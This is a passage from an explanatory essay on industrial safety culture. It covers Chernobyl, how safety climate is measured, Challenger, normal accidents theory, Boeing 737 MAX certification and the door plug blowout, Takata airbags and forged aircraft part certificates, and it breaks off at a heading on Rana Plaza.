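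This was especially dangerous because the reactor could also become unstable when its cooling water boiled. Steam absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so more steam could increase the power, which in turn produced more steam. During the test, the operators had withdrawn almost all the rods, which made both problems worse.

Staff at a similar plant in Lithuania had discovered the fault in the rods in 1983. The chief designer told the other plants about it and promised to change the design, but he never did. INSAG learned of this after its first report and revised its conclusions in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992).

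| Issue | INSAG's view in 1986 | INSAG's view in 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Running the reactor below 700 megawatts | The operators broke a rule | There was no such rule, though there should have been |
| Blocking an automatic shutdown linked to the turbines | It would have saved the reactor | Procedures required the block, and the shutdown might have destroyed the reactor sooner |
| Leaving too few rods in the reactor | The operators broke a rule | They did, but they did not know how unstable this made the reactor |
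| Inserting the emergency rods | No known fault | Probably a decisive cause of the final surge |

The group still condemned the operators for changing the test on the spot. When they could not reach the planned 700 megawatts, they went ahead at 200 without working out whether this was safe. But the group now found safety culture deficient among Soviet designers and regulators as well. An accident at a Leningrad reactor in 1975 had revealed similar weaknesses, and nobody had explained its causes to the operators at Chernobyl.

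Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who supervised the test, thought even the revised report was wrong on technical points. In Nuclear Engineering International, he disputed its account of the cooling water.

The revision makes a good case for looking beyond the operators, because even careful ones could not have corrected a fault that nobody had explained to them. But INSAG blamed poor safety culture in both reports, although it had changed its mind about much of what went wrong. Poor safety culture does not explain very much by itself if it fits two such different accounts.

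### Two definitions

INSAG first defined the term properly in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991). It meant the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, that give nuclear safety overriding priority, so that safety issues "receive the attention warranted by their significance". Managers had to assign clear responsibilities and provide enough staff, enough money and an internal safety unit that reported to senior management. Employees had to question what they were doing, because following good procedures mechanically was not enough. INSAG expected every organisation to reply that it already did all this, so it also listed signs that an outsider could check.

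In 1993 a British advisory committee on nuclear safety proposed a more neutral definition. It described safety culture as the product of people's values, attitudes, perceptions, skills and patterns of behaviour, which determine how committed an organisation is to managing safety and how well it does so. A reckless plant has a bad safety culture by this definition, rather than none at all, as it would by INSAG's. The British version suits researchers better because they can study safety culture in any workplace, but it is so broad that two researchers can use it and measure quite different things.

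### How the idea reached aviation

European air traffic organisations took little interest in safety culture until two accidents changed their minds. They had thought that good training, well-designed control rooms and written procedures were enough, according to *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture* (2024), an article from EUROCONTROL, the body that coordinates European air traffic.

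In October 2001 an airliner taking off in fog at Milan's Linate airport hit a business jet that had strayed onto the runway, and 118 people died. The airport had taken its old ground radar out of service before a replacement was working. In July 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing 71 people. A single Swiss controller was covering two workstations while his colleague rested. Managers had tolerated this arrangement on quiet nights for years, but on that night, maintenance work had also disabled part of the radar system and the main telephone lines.

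EUROCONTROL and two British universities then developed a safety culture survey, which organisations in 33 European states have since used. It has 48 questions on eight subjects, including management's commitment to safety, just culture and whether there are enough staff.

### How researchers measure it

Such surveys descend from a study of safety climate that the Israeli psychologist Dov Zohar published in 1980, six years before the Chernobyl accident. Safety climate is how seriously employees say safety is taken when they are surveyed at one point in time. Zohar gave a 40-item questionnaire to production workers in 20 Israeli factories and asked experienced safety inspectors to rank the factories. The workers' scores broadly agreed with the inspectors' rankings. Workers' views of management's attitude to safety were one of the most important parts of the score.

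In a typical questionnaire, people rate statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The EUROCONTROL survey includes the statement "My colleagues are committed to safety", which is quoted in an earlier version of *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture*. Suppose a worker gives that statement a 4, "My manager would stop an unsafe job" a 5, and "We take shortcuts to finish on time" a 4. Agreeing with the last statement is a bad sign, so the researcher subtracts that answer from 6 to get 2. The worker's score is the average, (4 + 5 + 2) ÷ 3, or about 3.7.

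Averaging these scores gives a figure for the whole crew, but it describes a shared climate only if the crew roughly agree. One common check compares the spread of their answers with the spread that random answers would produce:

agreement = 1 − (variance of the answers ÷ variance of random answers)

On a five-point scale, random answers have a variance of 2. If everyone in a crew answers 3, the agreement is 1. If half the crew answer 2 and half answer 4, the average is still 3, but the variance is 1 and the agreement is 0.5. Researchers often want at least 0.7 before they treat the average as a property of the group. The divided crew may be more interesting, because its day and night shifts may have different foremen.

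Maturity scales use descriptions instead of numbers. The best-known scale has five levels, called pathological, reactive, calculative, proactive and generative. *‘Ladder’-based safety culture assessments inversely predict safety outcomes* (Boskeljon-Horst, Sillem and Dekker, 2022) describes a survey of a Dutch air force helicopter squadron that used this scale. Each of the survey's 28 questions offered five descriptions of working life in random order. For a question about breaking rules, the lowest-level description was that people do not care about the rules as long as nobody catches them, and the highest was that colleagues trust crews to recognise when a regulation does not fit the situation.

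Interviews and site visits take longer than questionnaires, but an interviewer can ask when somebody last stopped a job and what the manager did next, and a visitor can check whether the faults that staff reported last month are still there. EUROCONTROL holds confidential workshops to find out the reasons for doubtful survey answers. Rolfsen's *Organisational and methodical results from a large scale assessment of safety culture* (2012) found that interviews and questionnaires gave different results at Norway's national railway administration, and concluded that questionnaires alone were insufficient.

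### Whether a better climate means fewer injuries

Researchers have combined many such surveys in meta-analyses. Two of the best known are by Michael Christian and colleagues (2009) and Jeremy Beus and colleagues (2010). These analyses report correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with zero meaning no relationship. A negative correlation here means that workplaces with better climate scores tend to have fewer injuries.

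| Relationship | Correlation | Better-scoring half with fewer injuries than the median |
|---|---|---|
| An individual's view of the climate, with accidents and injuries (Christian) | −0.14 | 54% |
| A group's shared view, with accidents and injuries (Christian) | −0.39 | 63% |
| An organisation's climate, with later injuries (Beus) | −0.24 | 58% |
| Earlier injuries, with an organisation's climate (Beus) | −0.29 | 59% |

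The last column restates the correlations as percentages, assuming for simplicity that climate scores and injuries both follow a bell curve. If climate were unrelated to injuries, the figure would be 50%. A manager can therefore learn something about injuries from an organisation's climate score, but it is a weak guide to any one workplace. In 2011, Jennifer Nahrgang and colleagues pooled 203 samples with more than 186,000 people and also found that a supportive environment, including safety climate, was linked to safety across industries.

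Beus and colleagues found that earlier injuries predicted climate scores slightly better than climate scores predicted later injuries, which shows why it is hard to tell what causes what. A worker who has just seen a colleague lose a finger will probably rate management lower, even if management hasn't changed. Dangerous work could also cause both the injuries and the low scores. Measuring climate before counting injuries only partly helps, because a plant with many injuries last year is likely to have many next year too.

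Experiments are more convincing. In one that Zohar published in 2002, supervisors received weekly feedback, based on interviews with their workers, on how often they talked about safety, and they began to talk about it more. Minor injuries fell, more workers wore earplugs and safety climate scores rose. Supervisors in the comparison groups did not change how often they talked about safety. This is good evidence that supervisors affect everyday injuries, but much weaker evidence about disasters, which are so rare that they hardly appear in any of these studies.

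### Challenger and the normalisation of deviance

Three months before Chernobyl, the space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Each joint in its booster rockets had two rubber rings to seal in hot gas, and the rings in one joint had failed. Engineers had been finding damaged rings on returned boosters since 1981.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan traced how the engineers came to accept damage to the rings. The original design did not allow for any. When the engineers first found some, they investigated, calculated that the ring could survive considerably more, noted that there was a second ring behind it, and classified the risk as acceptable. The next damaged ring was then within the range they expected, and when they found worse damage, they widened the range. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance,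 in which a departure from a safety rule or expectation comes to seem normal because nothing has yet gone wrong.

The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in the unusual cold but could not prove it was dangerous. NASA managers challenged them, and the company's managers withdrew the advice. The discussion concentrated on the flights with damaged rings, which made the evidence look weaker than it was. The rings had been damaged on all four earlier flights below 65°F, but on only three of the 20 warmer flights.

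Vaughan's most important finding is that these people were mostly following NASA's rules. They held the required reviews and filled in the required forms, so a manager who looked only for rule-breaking would have missed the problem. Likewise, when helicopters flew beneath landing aircraft in Washington, many of the encounters were legal.

The concept is easy to misuse after an accident. Engineers often find that a part behaves differently from the design and correctly decide that it is still safe, but those decisions are rarely written about. The concept is more useful before an accident, when people can ask what result would make the engineers stop and whether they wrote it down before they saw the latest damage.

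### Are some accidents unavoidable?

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that technologies that are both complex and tightly coupled will have serious accidents however hard people try to prevent them. A system is complex if its parts can affect one another in ways that operators do not expect and cannot easily see. It is tightly coupled if one step quickly leads to the next, with little slack for recovery. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a problem in one department seldom does serious damage to another. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, so small failures can combine in ways nobody foresaw, faster than the operators can work out what is happening.

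Other researchers thought this was too pessimistic. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear plants that had few accidents despite very dangerous work, and called them high-reliability organisations. These organisations trained constantly, built in backups, treated small failures as warnings and let the people closest to a problem make decisions about it.

The main dispute was about backups. Suppose a joint has two seals, one backing up the other, and each fails once in 100 launches. If the failures are independent, both seals fail only once in 10,000 launches. But if cold weather also stiffens both seals so much that neither works once in 1,000 launches, the joint fails about 11 times in 10,000 launches, eleven times as often as the engineers calculated.

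Backups can also add new dangers. *Taming Prometheus* (Silbey 2009), a review of research on safety culture, recounts a case from the political scientist Scott Sagan, who searched declassified files for near misses with American nuclear weapons. The United States kept nuclear-armed bombers in the air as a backup to its missiles. In January 1968 one of them crashed in Greenland, which would not have happened without the backup. The conventional explosives in all four of its bombs went off and scattered radioactive debris, but there was no nuclear explosion.

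Sagan also found that military units kept near misses secret from one another because they were rivals or feared bad publicity. He concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the evidence better. Silbey adds that the high-reliability researchers kept revising their criteria. Early on, they said such organisations could not safely learn by trial and error, but later praised them for doing so.

Perrow's theory has a similar weakness, because a defender can always explain a safe record by saying that the accident has not happened yet. Airlines are also a difficult case for the theory. Perrow classed aircraft as complex, tightly coupled systems, yet the risk of dying on a flight in 2018–22 was only about one eighteenth of what it had been in 1978–87, the decade in which he published his book. He may be right that accidents will never stop altogether, but his theory gives little idea of how rare people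 can make them.

### The case against safety culture

Silbey mainly objects that managers treat culture as a tool they can install. To sociologists, culture is the whole system of meanings and habits in which people act, including their conflicts over pay, power and what counts as a risk. A company cannot order a new culture, and when it tries, she argues, it usually measures the attitudes of its lowest-ranking workers and makes them responsible for dangers that their superiors created.

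One of her examples predates Chernobyl. In December 1984 gas from an American-owned pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. A spokesman for the American chemical industry pointed to differences in "safety culture" between the United States and other countries. Eight months later, the same company's plant in West Virginia had a similar but far less deadly accident, and inspectors found hundreds of long-standing violations there.

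The oil company BP made a subtler mistake at its Texas City refinery, where an explosion killed 15 people in 2005. BP judged safety largely by individual injuries, such as those from slips and falls, which were becoming less common. But these injuries were a poor guide to whether its equipment might explode, much as steel mills could reduce minor injuries without preventing severe ones. BP also named tired workers as a cause, but an independent panel replied that they were tired because management relied on routine overtime instead of hiring more people.

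In a 2000 review, the Dutch researcher Frank Guldenmund found that researchers had defined safety culture and safety climate poorly and were confused about their causes, content and effects. This can make explanations circular. If careless behaviour is part of the definition of a poor safety culture, an investigator who says that poor culture caused the carelessness hasn't explained it. Myers, Nyce and Dekker (2016) argue that studying only the "safety" part of a culture loses much of what makes the idea of culture useful.

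The most damaging evidence against safety surveys came from the Norwegian oil platform Snorre Alpha. In a 2003 survey, its workers described safety there favourably. In November 2004, Statoil, which ran the platform, lost control of a well during a repair, and gas rose from the seabed around the platform. The gas did not ignite, and the crew stopped the leak. Investigators found that staff had ignored procedures, assessed risks badly and planned the work with too little involvement from managers. In *Vulnerability and imagination in the Snorre A gas blowout and recovery*, Wackers and Coeckelbergh (2008) blame a business culture that had made safety-critical work part of its drive for better performance. In 2009, the researcher Stian Antonsen compared the survey with the investigations. They seemed to describe two different workplaces, and he concluded that such surveys had little ability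 to predict accidents.

Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues reported a similar result from the Dutch squadron. Of those who answered the question about breaking rules, 63% chose the highest description. A few weeks later, a crew hit a light post with their helicopter's rotor while looking for a place to park. The investigators partly blamed the crew's departures from rules and procedures.

A single accident and 31 completed questionnaires are far too little evidence for the title's claim that such assessments "inversely predict" safety. Part of the contradiction comes from the scale, which gives its highest rating to crews that use their own judgement, while the investigators measured the same crew against the rulebook. The survey also contained a useful warning that the squadron's generally high ratings obscured. On a question about learning from incidents, 39% said that nothing changed, and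 the investigators noted that a helicopter had hit a container while taxiing three years earlier.

### What users of the concept reply

Many people who run these surveys agree that the scores are a poor guide on their own. A committee of the US National Academies, quoted in the Academies' *Safety Culture* (2024), called survey metrics "the least important aspect of culture assessment and change". The committee thought the main benefit came from the conversations afterwards, in which managers ask about the reasons for the answers and employees suggest changes. On this view, surveys are still worth running, but Antonsen's result is a reason not to treat a good score as proof of safety.

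They can also answer Silbey's complaint that the concept blames the people at the bottom. INSAG used the concept in 1992 to criticise designers and regulators, and the BP panel used it to criticise the company's board. Norwegian law goes further and requires the responsible company to promote a sound health, safety and environment culture (the rule is reproduced in Havtil's *HSE and Culture*). Inspectors cannot measure compliance with an instrument, but the rule gives regulators a reason to ask managers about staffing, deadlines and what happens to people who complain.

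These replies are convincing only if managers follow up on the answers and employees trust them enough to answer honestly. The FAA surveyed its aviation safety office in 2022 and again in 2023. The second survey had more than 80 questions, but each employee was given only 20 so that most could finish in under eight minutes. Officials reported that staff felt free to speak up without fear of retaliation. But only 37% responded, compared with at least 70% in similar surveys at the American nuclear regulator. Accident investigators later found fear of retaliation in a different part of the FAA, its air traffic organisation. People who are afraid to speak up may also be afraid to fill in a survey, even an anonymous one. The FAA would therefore need to know why almost two thirds of the office did not respond before it could rely on the answers it received.

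## The Boeing 737 MAX: delegated certification and safety management systems

The FAA decides whether new aircraft designs are safe, but it leaves much of the checking to employees of the manufacturer, who know the aircraft best. This arrangement, called delegated certification, drew criticism after two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, killing all 346 people aboard. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) had pushed the nose down.

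### How the software came to rely on one sensor

Boeing launched the MAX in 2011 to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus. The new engines were larger, so Boeing mounted them higher and further forward. When the nose was pointing steeply up, the engines produced extra lift that tended to raise it further. As the aircraft approached a stall, the point at which the wings lose lift, the control column would have felt lighter than the safety rules allowed. MCAS countered this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail, to push the nose down.

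The first version of MCAS was meant for rare manoeuvres at high speed. It acted only if the wings met the air at a steep angle and the aircraft was under a strong g-force, and it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Flight tests in 2016 showed that the MAX needed similar help at low speed. Because the tail has less effect at low speeds, Boeing let MCAS move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees. Boeing also dropped the g-force condition, since slow flight does not produce strong g-forces, which left the angle as the only trigger. The aircraft had two sensors to measure this angle, but MCAS used only one on any flight. If the pilots corrected the movement, MCAS could act again seconds later.

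Whether one sensor is good enough depends on what happens when it fails. Aviation regulators allow less severe failures to happen more often. The last column applies their limits to an imaginary fleet of 4,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year.

| Severity | Permitted frequency | In the imaginary fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Major | 1 in 100,000 flight hours | 120 a year |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | About 1 a year |
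| Catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion, and never from a single failure | 1 in about 80 years |

Boeing rated a false activation of the MCAS flight-control software in normal flight as "major" because it assumed that pilots would recognise it and respond within about four seconds. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes a simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and considered the result catastrophic. If Boeing had rated a false activation as catastrophic, the rules would have forbidden a design in which one broken sensor could cause it.

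Boeing told airline pilots almost nothing about MCAS. It asked the FAA for permission to leave the system out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. Boeing had a financial reason to play down the differences from older 737s. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA made the airline's pilots train in a simulator instead of taking a short computer course.

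On 28 October 2018 a newly fitted sensor on a Lion Air MAX gave false readings, and MCAS began pushing the nose down. A third pilot, who happened to be in the cockpit, told the crew to cut the electric power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The captain reported some of the warnings but not the stabiliser's movements or the switches that had stopped them. The next day's crew therefore did not know the remedy, and MCAS activated more than 20 times on their flight before the aircraft hit the Java Sea, killing 189 people.

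The FAA sent airlines instructions for cutting the power. That December its analysts estimated that the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed the software, but the agency let it keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after another sensor failed, killing 157 people. Regulators then grounded the aircraft worldwide. The FAA cleared it to fly again in November 2020. MCAS now compared both sensors and could act only once each time the angle became too steep, and pilots had to train in a simulator.

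### How delegation works and where it broke down

Congress first allowed the government to delegate certification work in the 1920s, and a 2005 rule expanded delegation to whole organisations. Boeing received its current type of delegated authority in 2009. More than 1,000 of its employees now approve designs, witness tests and inspect aircraft on the FAA's behalf, according to the *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report*, which independent experts and FAA staff wrote at Congress's request.

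To show that a flight control meets a safety rule, Boeing's engineers write an analysis. A delegate, who is also a Boeing engineer, reviews it and signs the finding for the FAA. The delegate must act independently of Boeing in this role, although Boeing pays the delegate's salary. The FAA decides which findings to make itself and supervises the rest. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans.

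Delegated certification depends on the FAA knowing enough to choose well what to delegate. Boeing described MCAS to different FAA offices at different times, and some officials who knew about the weak early version did not learn how much stronger it had become. Delegates also had reason to keep quiet. In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39% of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

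Some of the worst failures involved decisions that the FAA had kept for itself. An FAA group decided what training pilots needed, and in 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived that group about when MCAS could operate. Prosecutors charged only one of the pilots, and a jury acquitted him. The FAA also decided to keep the MAX flying after the first crash.

### What a safety management system is

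Airlines had already adopted a different approach to safety, which Congress extended to manufacturers after the crashes. A safety management system is a documented routine for finding hazards, rating risks, acting on them and checking the result, with a named manager answerable for it. It has four parts:

- Safety policy sets goals and says who is responsible for what.
- Risk management identifies hazards, rates each by likelihood and severity, and chooses a remedy.
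- Assurance checks whether the remedy worked.
- Promotion covers training and communication, so that employees know how to take part.

The "accountable executive" is a senior person who controls money and operations. A safety manager runs the system day to day. American airlines have had to employ a director of safety since the 1990s, and a 2015 rule required them to have a full safety management system. The director collects reports, follows trends and warns the executive, but the managers who run flying and maintenance still have to fix the hazards. Like the safety men in the steel mills, the director is effective only if somebody with a budget acts on the advice.

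In 2009 Boeing told the FAA that it expected the actual benefits of a safety management system for its own safety and compliance to be "small". It promised to introduce one in a 2015 settlement over alleged quality and certification lapses, and the FAA accepted Boeing's voluntary system in December 2020. A rule making these systems compulsory for manufacturers took effect on 28 May 2024 and gave Boeing and most others until May 2027 to comply.

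### One hazard, from first reports to the door plug

Boeing's voluntary system had already failed to stop a known hazard when that rule took effect (NTSB, *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282*, 2025).

When factory workers removed a part that inspectors had already accepted, they had to create a "removal record" so that colleagues knew what to put back and inspectors knew to check it. The instructions ran to more than 50 pages and listed more exceptions than cases that required a record. Boeing revised them 11 times between 2013 and 2023, but workers kept removing parts without records. The problem appeared in employees' reports, internal audits and 16 compliance cases with the FAA.

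In June 2023 Boeing opened a formal risk assessment called "Removals". The rating in such an assessment depends on how people describe the hazard. If they describe it as a missing record, it sounds like a minor paperwork fault, even though an aircraft could leave the factory with a part unfastened, which could kill everyone aboard. In July Boeing sent another reminder of the rules, having issued several since 2020. Proper assurance would have included checking whether the earlier reminders had made undocumented removals rarer.

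The assessment was still open that September, when a new 737 MAX arrived with five faulty rivets beside a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit. To reach the rivets, somebody had to remove the four bolts that held the plug down and open it. The only member of the door team with real experience of plugs was on leave. Nobody created a removal record, so no inspector checked the plug afterwards. Someone closed it the next day without the bolts. A photograph in workers' text messages shows three of the empty bolt positions, but insulation and wall panels soon covered them. The NTSB never found out who had opened or closed the plug.

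The plug crept upwards over the next 154 flights, according to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB finds systemic failures with FAA, Boeing*. On 5 January 2024 it blew out as Alaska Airlines Flight 1282 climbed through 14,830 feet. Eight of the 177 people aboard had minor injuries. The two seats nearest the hole were empty because the passengers booked in them had arrived late. Michigan Public (2025) reports that even one of the four bolts could have prevented the blowout.

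Boeing finished the remedy afterwards. It revised the instructions in June 2024 and now lets only people with extra training start a removal in its computer system. Boeing had identified the right hazard through its safety management system three months before the problem arose on this aircraft, so its main failure was not following through quickly enough.

The NTSB blamed Boeing's training, guidance and oversight, and named the FAA's weak auditing as a contributing factor. FAA inspectors had carried out 76 audits at the factory in the year to September 2023 and recorded 68 alleged violations. None concerned the removal instructions, although inspectors knew these had a history of problems. The FAA had accepted each of Boeing's earlier remedies, and it normally destroyed enforcement records five years after closing a case, which made a ten-year pattern hard to see. None of the FAA inspectors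 the NTSB interviewed had audited Boeing's safety management system.

### Managers and staff

The expert panel published its report in February 2024, seven weeks after the blowout. It had interviewed more than 250 people at Boeing and the FAA, studied seven surveys and read over 4,000 pages of company documents. It made 27 findings and 53 recommendations.

The panel mainly criticised a "disconnect" between senior managers and everyone else on safety culture. Executives described a "safety journey", but many employees did not know what the company's safety programmes were for. Employees doubted that Speak Up, the internal reporting system, was anonymous and preferred to tell their managers, who did not always enter the concern into the system. A manager could end up investigating a report from his own department while setting the pay of the people in it. Product safety made up only about 4%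 of the annual bonus award for executives in 2022.

These findings rest mostly on interviews, and some employees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand. The NTSB heard a milder account from a much smaller group on the 737 line. Most were comfortable raising concerns with a manager, though some feared reprisals, and none could explain what a safety management system was. The NTSB had planned a wider survey but dropped it after a seven-week strike, because the answers would no longer have reflected conditions in 2023.

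### What Boeing and the FAA have changed

The FAA accepted all 53 recommendations in its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), 44 of them addressed to Boeing alone. New members of the door team must now watch each task, do it with help and then do it ten times under supervision. An unfinished 737 may not move along the production line until workers have completed set tasks or managers have assessed the risk of moving it. Boeing has also designed a door plug with backup catches that block the wall panels unless the catches are engaged. It expected to start fitting the new plug in 2026. The plug is probably the most reliable of these changes, since it works even when somebody forgets the paperwork.

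After the blowout, the FAA limited 737 production to 38 a month and started hiring more inspectors. It raised the limit to 42 in October 2025. OPB (2025) reports that the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, credited Boeing's new chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, with many safety improvements but said the company needed to do more. The NTSB has asked the FAA to appoint an independent panel to review Boeing's safety culture.

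A law that Congress passed in December 2020 narrowed delegation. The FAA must now approve each delegate individually, and it cannot delegate a system's safety assessment until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will react. This requirement addresses the four-second assumption. Boeing stopped having its design engineers manage its delegates in 2021, but the expert panel found that retaliation was still possible, particularly through pay and the order of layoffs.

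In 2019 the FAA had also stopped Boeing from issuing the final safety certificate for each new MAX, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787. In September 2025 it gave part of this power back, with Boeing and the FAA issuing certificates in alternate weeks. Earlier that month it had proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for violations around the time of the blowout. In one, a Boeing employee pressed a delegate to approve a MAX so that the company could deliver it on schedule, although the delegate believed the plane did not meet the standards.

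### Should the FAA take the work back?

Critics of delegation see a conflict of interest that no procedure can remove. The House committee's Democratic staff attributed the FAA's weak oversight to "regulatory capture", in which an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates. The staff also noted that Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the MAX's certification had complied with the rules. If so, the rules allowed a manufacturer to certify a deadly design.

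Defenders of delegation reply that the FAA could not do the work itself. In 2019 its acting head, Daniel Elwell, told the Senate that ending delegation would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. An advisory committee appointed by the Department of Transportation concluded in 2020 that delegation was sound in principle but needed improvement. On this view, the delegates had the right expertise, but Boeing put pressure on them and withheld information from the FAA.

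A regulator can fail because it isn't independent of the industry it oversees or because it lacks technical competence. The National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024) lists both among the weaknesses of Japan's nuclear regulator before the Fukushima disaster. Ending delegation would make the FAA more independent of manufacturers, but it would also worsen the FAA's lack of technical competence, for years at least.

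The evidence from Boeing gives little reason to expect the FAA would do better on its own. The agency knew about the removals problem for years but accepted remedies that did not work, and its managers kept the MAX flying after the first crash. But the remaining pressure on delegates is serious, because it comes from the company that sets their pay. FAA managers have added to that pressure. The expert panel heard of cases in which they made agreements with Boeing that overruled delegates and FAA specialists without consulting either group.

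A third option would be to keep expert inspectors but have someone other than the manufacturer employ them, as American boiler law does by relying on inspectors from insurance companies. This would be harder to arrange for aircraft, because few people outside Boeing know a 737 well enough to judge a change to its flight controls.

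## Takata airbags and Rana Plaza: responsibility for suppliers

The bolts in the Alaska Airlines door plug went missing in Boeing's own factory, where Boeing's inspectors could have looked for them. But many of the parts in a car or an aircraft come from other companies, and the manufacturer that assembles them may judge their quality mainly from the supplier's test reports and certificates. A company that sells clothes may never see the building where workers sew them.

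### Airbags that became dangerous with age

An airbag's inflator is a metal canister packed with solid propellant. In a crash the propellant burns almost instantly and sends gas through nozzles into the bag. In the late 1990s the Japanese supplier Takata began developing inflators that used ammonium nitrate, which is also an ingredient of fertiliser and industrial explosives. The pressure stays safe only if the nozzles can release the gas about as fast as the propellant produces it:

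gas produced per second = propellant density × burning surface × burning rate

In an engineering report, Takata (2016) explained how ageing upsets this balance. Over about ten years, moisture seeps into the canister, mostly past a rubber sealing ring. When the inflator heats above roughly 50°C, water moves from a small booster charge into the main propellant, then back as it cools. Repeated over years, this cycle opens tiny pores in the propellant. Eventually the propellant burns so fast that the pressure bursts the canister and throws pieces of metal at the people in the car.

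The federal crash test could not have revealed this fault, because it uses new cars. The earliest ruptures from ageing took about seven years, and most took at least ten. Inflators performed normally until then, so testing a five-year-old one would not have revealed the fault either. The industry's standard leak test also missed the slow seepage that let in most of the water. By May 2016 Takata had test-fired about 245,000 inflators taken from customers' cars, and 660 had ruptured. About one in 170 of those from the most humid zone ruptured, and none from the driest did.

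Takata had also lied to the car makers it supplied. It knew from about 2000 that some inflators did not meet their specifications and that some had ruptured in tests, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Takata Corporation Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $1 Billion* (2017). It sent them false reports that left out ruptures, and it disciplined nobody for this until 2015. Honest reports would have told car makers that the design was risky, though perhaps not that an inflator which passed every test could become deadly a decade later. Somebody had to test old inflators to learn that.

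Of the $1 billion, $850 million was for the car makers' recall costs and $125 million for injured people. Safety Research & Strategies' *Who Are the Victims of Takata's Fraud?* objects to treating the car makers as victims. Inflators had ruptured in a BMW in 2003 and a Honda in 2004. Honda's first recall, in 2008, covered only 4,000 vehicles, and by 2009 the company knew of 11 ruptures and one death. Those ruptures were enough to show Honda that something was wrong, even if it believed Takata's false reports.

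### Finding 67 million airbags

Nineteen vehicle makers had bought the inflators, so choosing a different brand of car gave a driver little protection. American recalls eventually covered more than 67 million airbags, according to NHTSA's *Consumer Alert*, which lists 28 confirmed deaths and at least 400 reported injuries in the United States.

At first there were too few replacement parts. In November 2014, Insurance Journal reported that car makers had repaired about 6% of the affected vehicles. Some early replacements were new Takata inflators of the same type, which would also need replacing later. NHTSA sorted the vehicles into 12 groups so that the most dangerous got parts first, but it acknowledges that all 12 manufacturers with vehicles in the top three groups missed the deadline at the end of 2017.

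Later the main difficulty was finding the owners. *Update on the State of the Takata Airbag Recalls* (Buretta, 2020), a report by the independent monitor of the repairs, found that once manufacturers had repaired 60% of the cars in a recall, registration records were wrong for about half of the rest. Manufacturers tried text messages, home visits and mobile repair vans, and by December 2020 they had dealt with 79% of the inflators in the first ten groups. But old cars change hands often, and some owners never respond. Honda made more than 300 attempts to reach the owner of a 2002 Accord before its airbag killed somebody in Kentucky, according to Claims Journal's *U.S. Confirms Another Honda Death from Faulty Air Bag* (2022). In 2026 more than 4.8 million American vehicles still needed the repair, according to CARFAX data published by Car Dealership Guy, a trade newsletter.

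All 28 deaths involved inflators without a drying agent. In November 2026 Honda and Toyota recalled another 1.6 million vehicles whose inflators do contain one (Claims Journal, *Honda, Toyota Recalling 1.6 Million Vehicles Over Takata Airbag Rupture Risk*, 2026). None of these inflators had ruptured. The car makers acted because independent testers had found early signs that the propellant was deteriorating.

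### Part numbers and release certificates

Car makers normally approve a part before a supplier starts mass production. The supplier submits samples, measurements and test results, and signs a statement that the part meets the specification. Part numbers and batch codes help the car maker work out which vehicles contain a part. Approval and tracing both depend on honest records. Takata undermined the approval process with false reports, and an engineer at GM made tracing harder by changing the ignition switch without changing its part number.

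Aviation adds a document for each part or batch, called an authorised release certificate. An approved organisation signs the certificate, which gives the part number, any serial or batch number, and whether the part is new, repaired or overhauled. Mechanics generally may not fit an engine part without one. Airlines must retire some rotating engine parts after a fixed number of flights, so they keep records for those parts going back to the factory.

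AOG Technics, a British trader, sold more than 60,000 engine parts with forged certificates between January 2019 and July 2023. Its director, Jose Alejandro Zamora Yrala, altered genuine certificates on his home computer and invented sales and quality managers to sign documents, according to the Serious Fraud Office's *SFO secures 4-year prison sentence for aircraft parts fraud* (2026). Thousands of the parts were second-hand and came with false information about their origin and condition, according to Aviation Week's *UK Serious Fraud Office Secures Conviction In AOG Technics Case*.

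The trade magazine Airline Routes & Ground Services credits an engineer at the Portuguese airline TAP with exposing the fraud. After the engineer became suspicious, TAP asked Safran, the French manufacturer named on a certificate, whether the document was genuine, and Safran said it was fake. The forgeries had gone on for more than four years because buyers trusted the certificates without checking with the company that had supposedly issued them.

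Traceability worked much better once people knew which supplier to look for. British, American and European regulators issued alerts, and airlines and repair shops could search their records for anything that had come from AOG. Airlines found these parts far more easily than Honda could find a 2002 Accord because airlines, unlike private motorists, have to keep maintenance records. Airlines had to ground aircraft even if the parts were in perfect condition, since nobody could trust the parts' histories. The parts had sold for £6.9 million, and airlines and manufacturers lost more than £39.3 million.

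### A building that the auditors did not check

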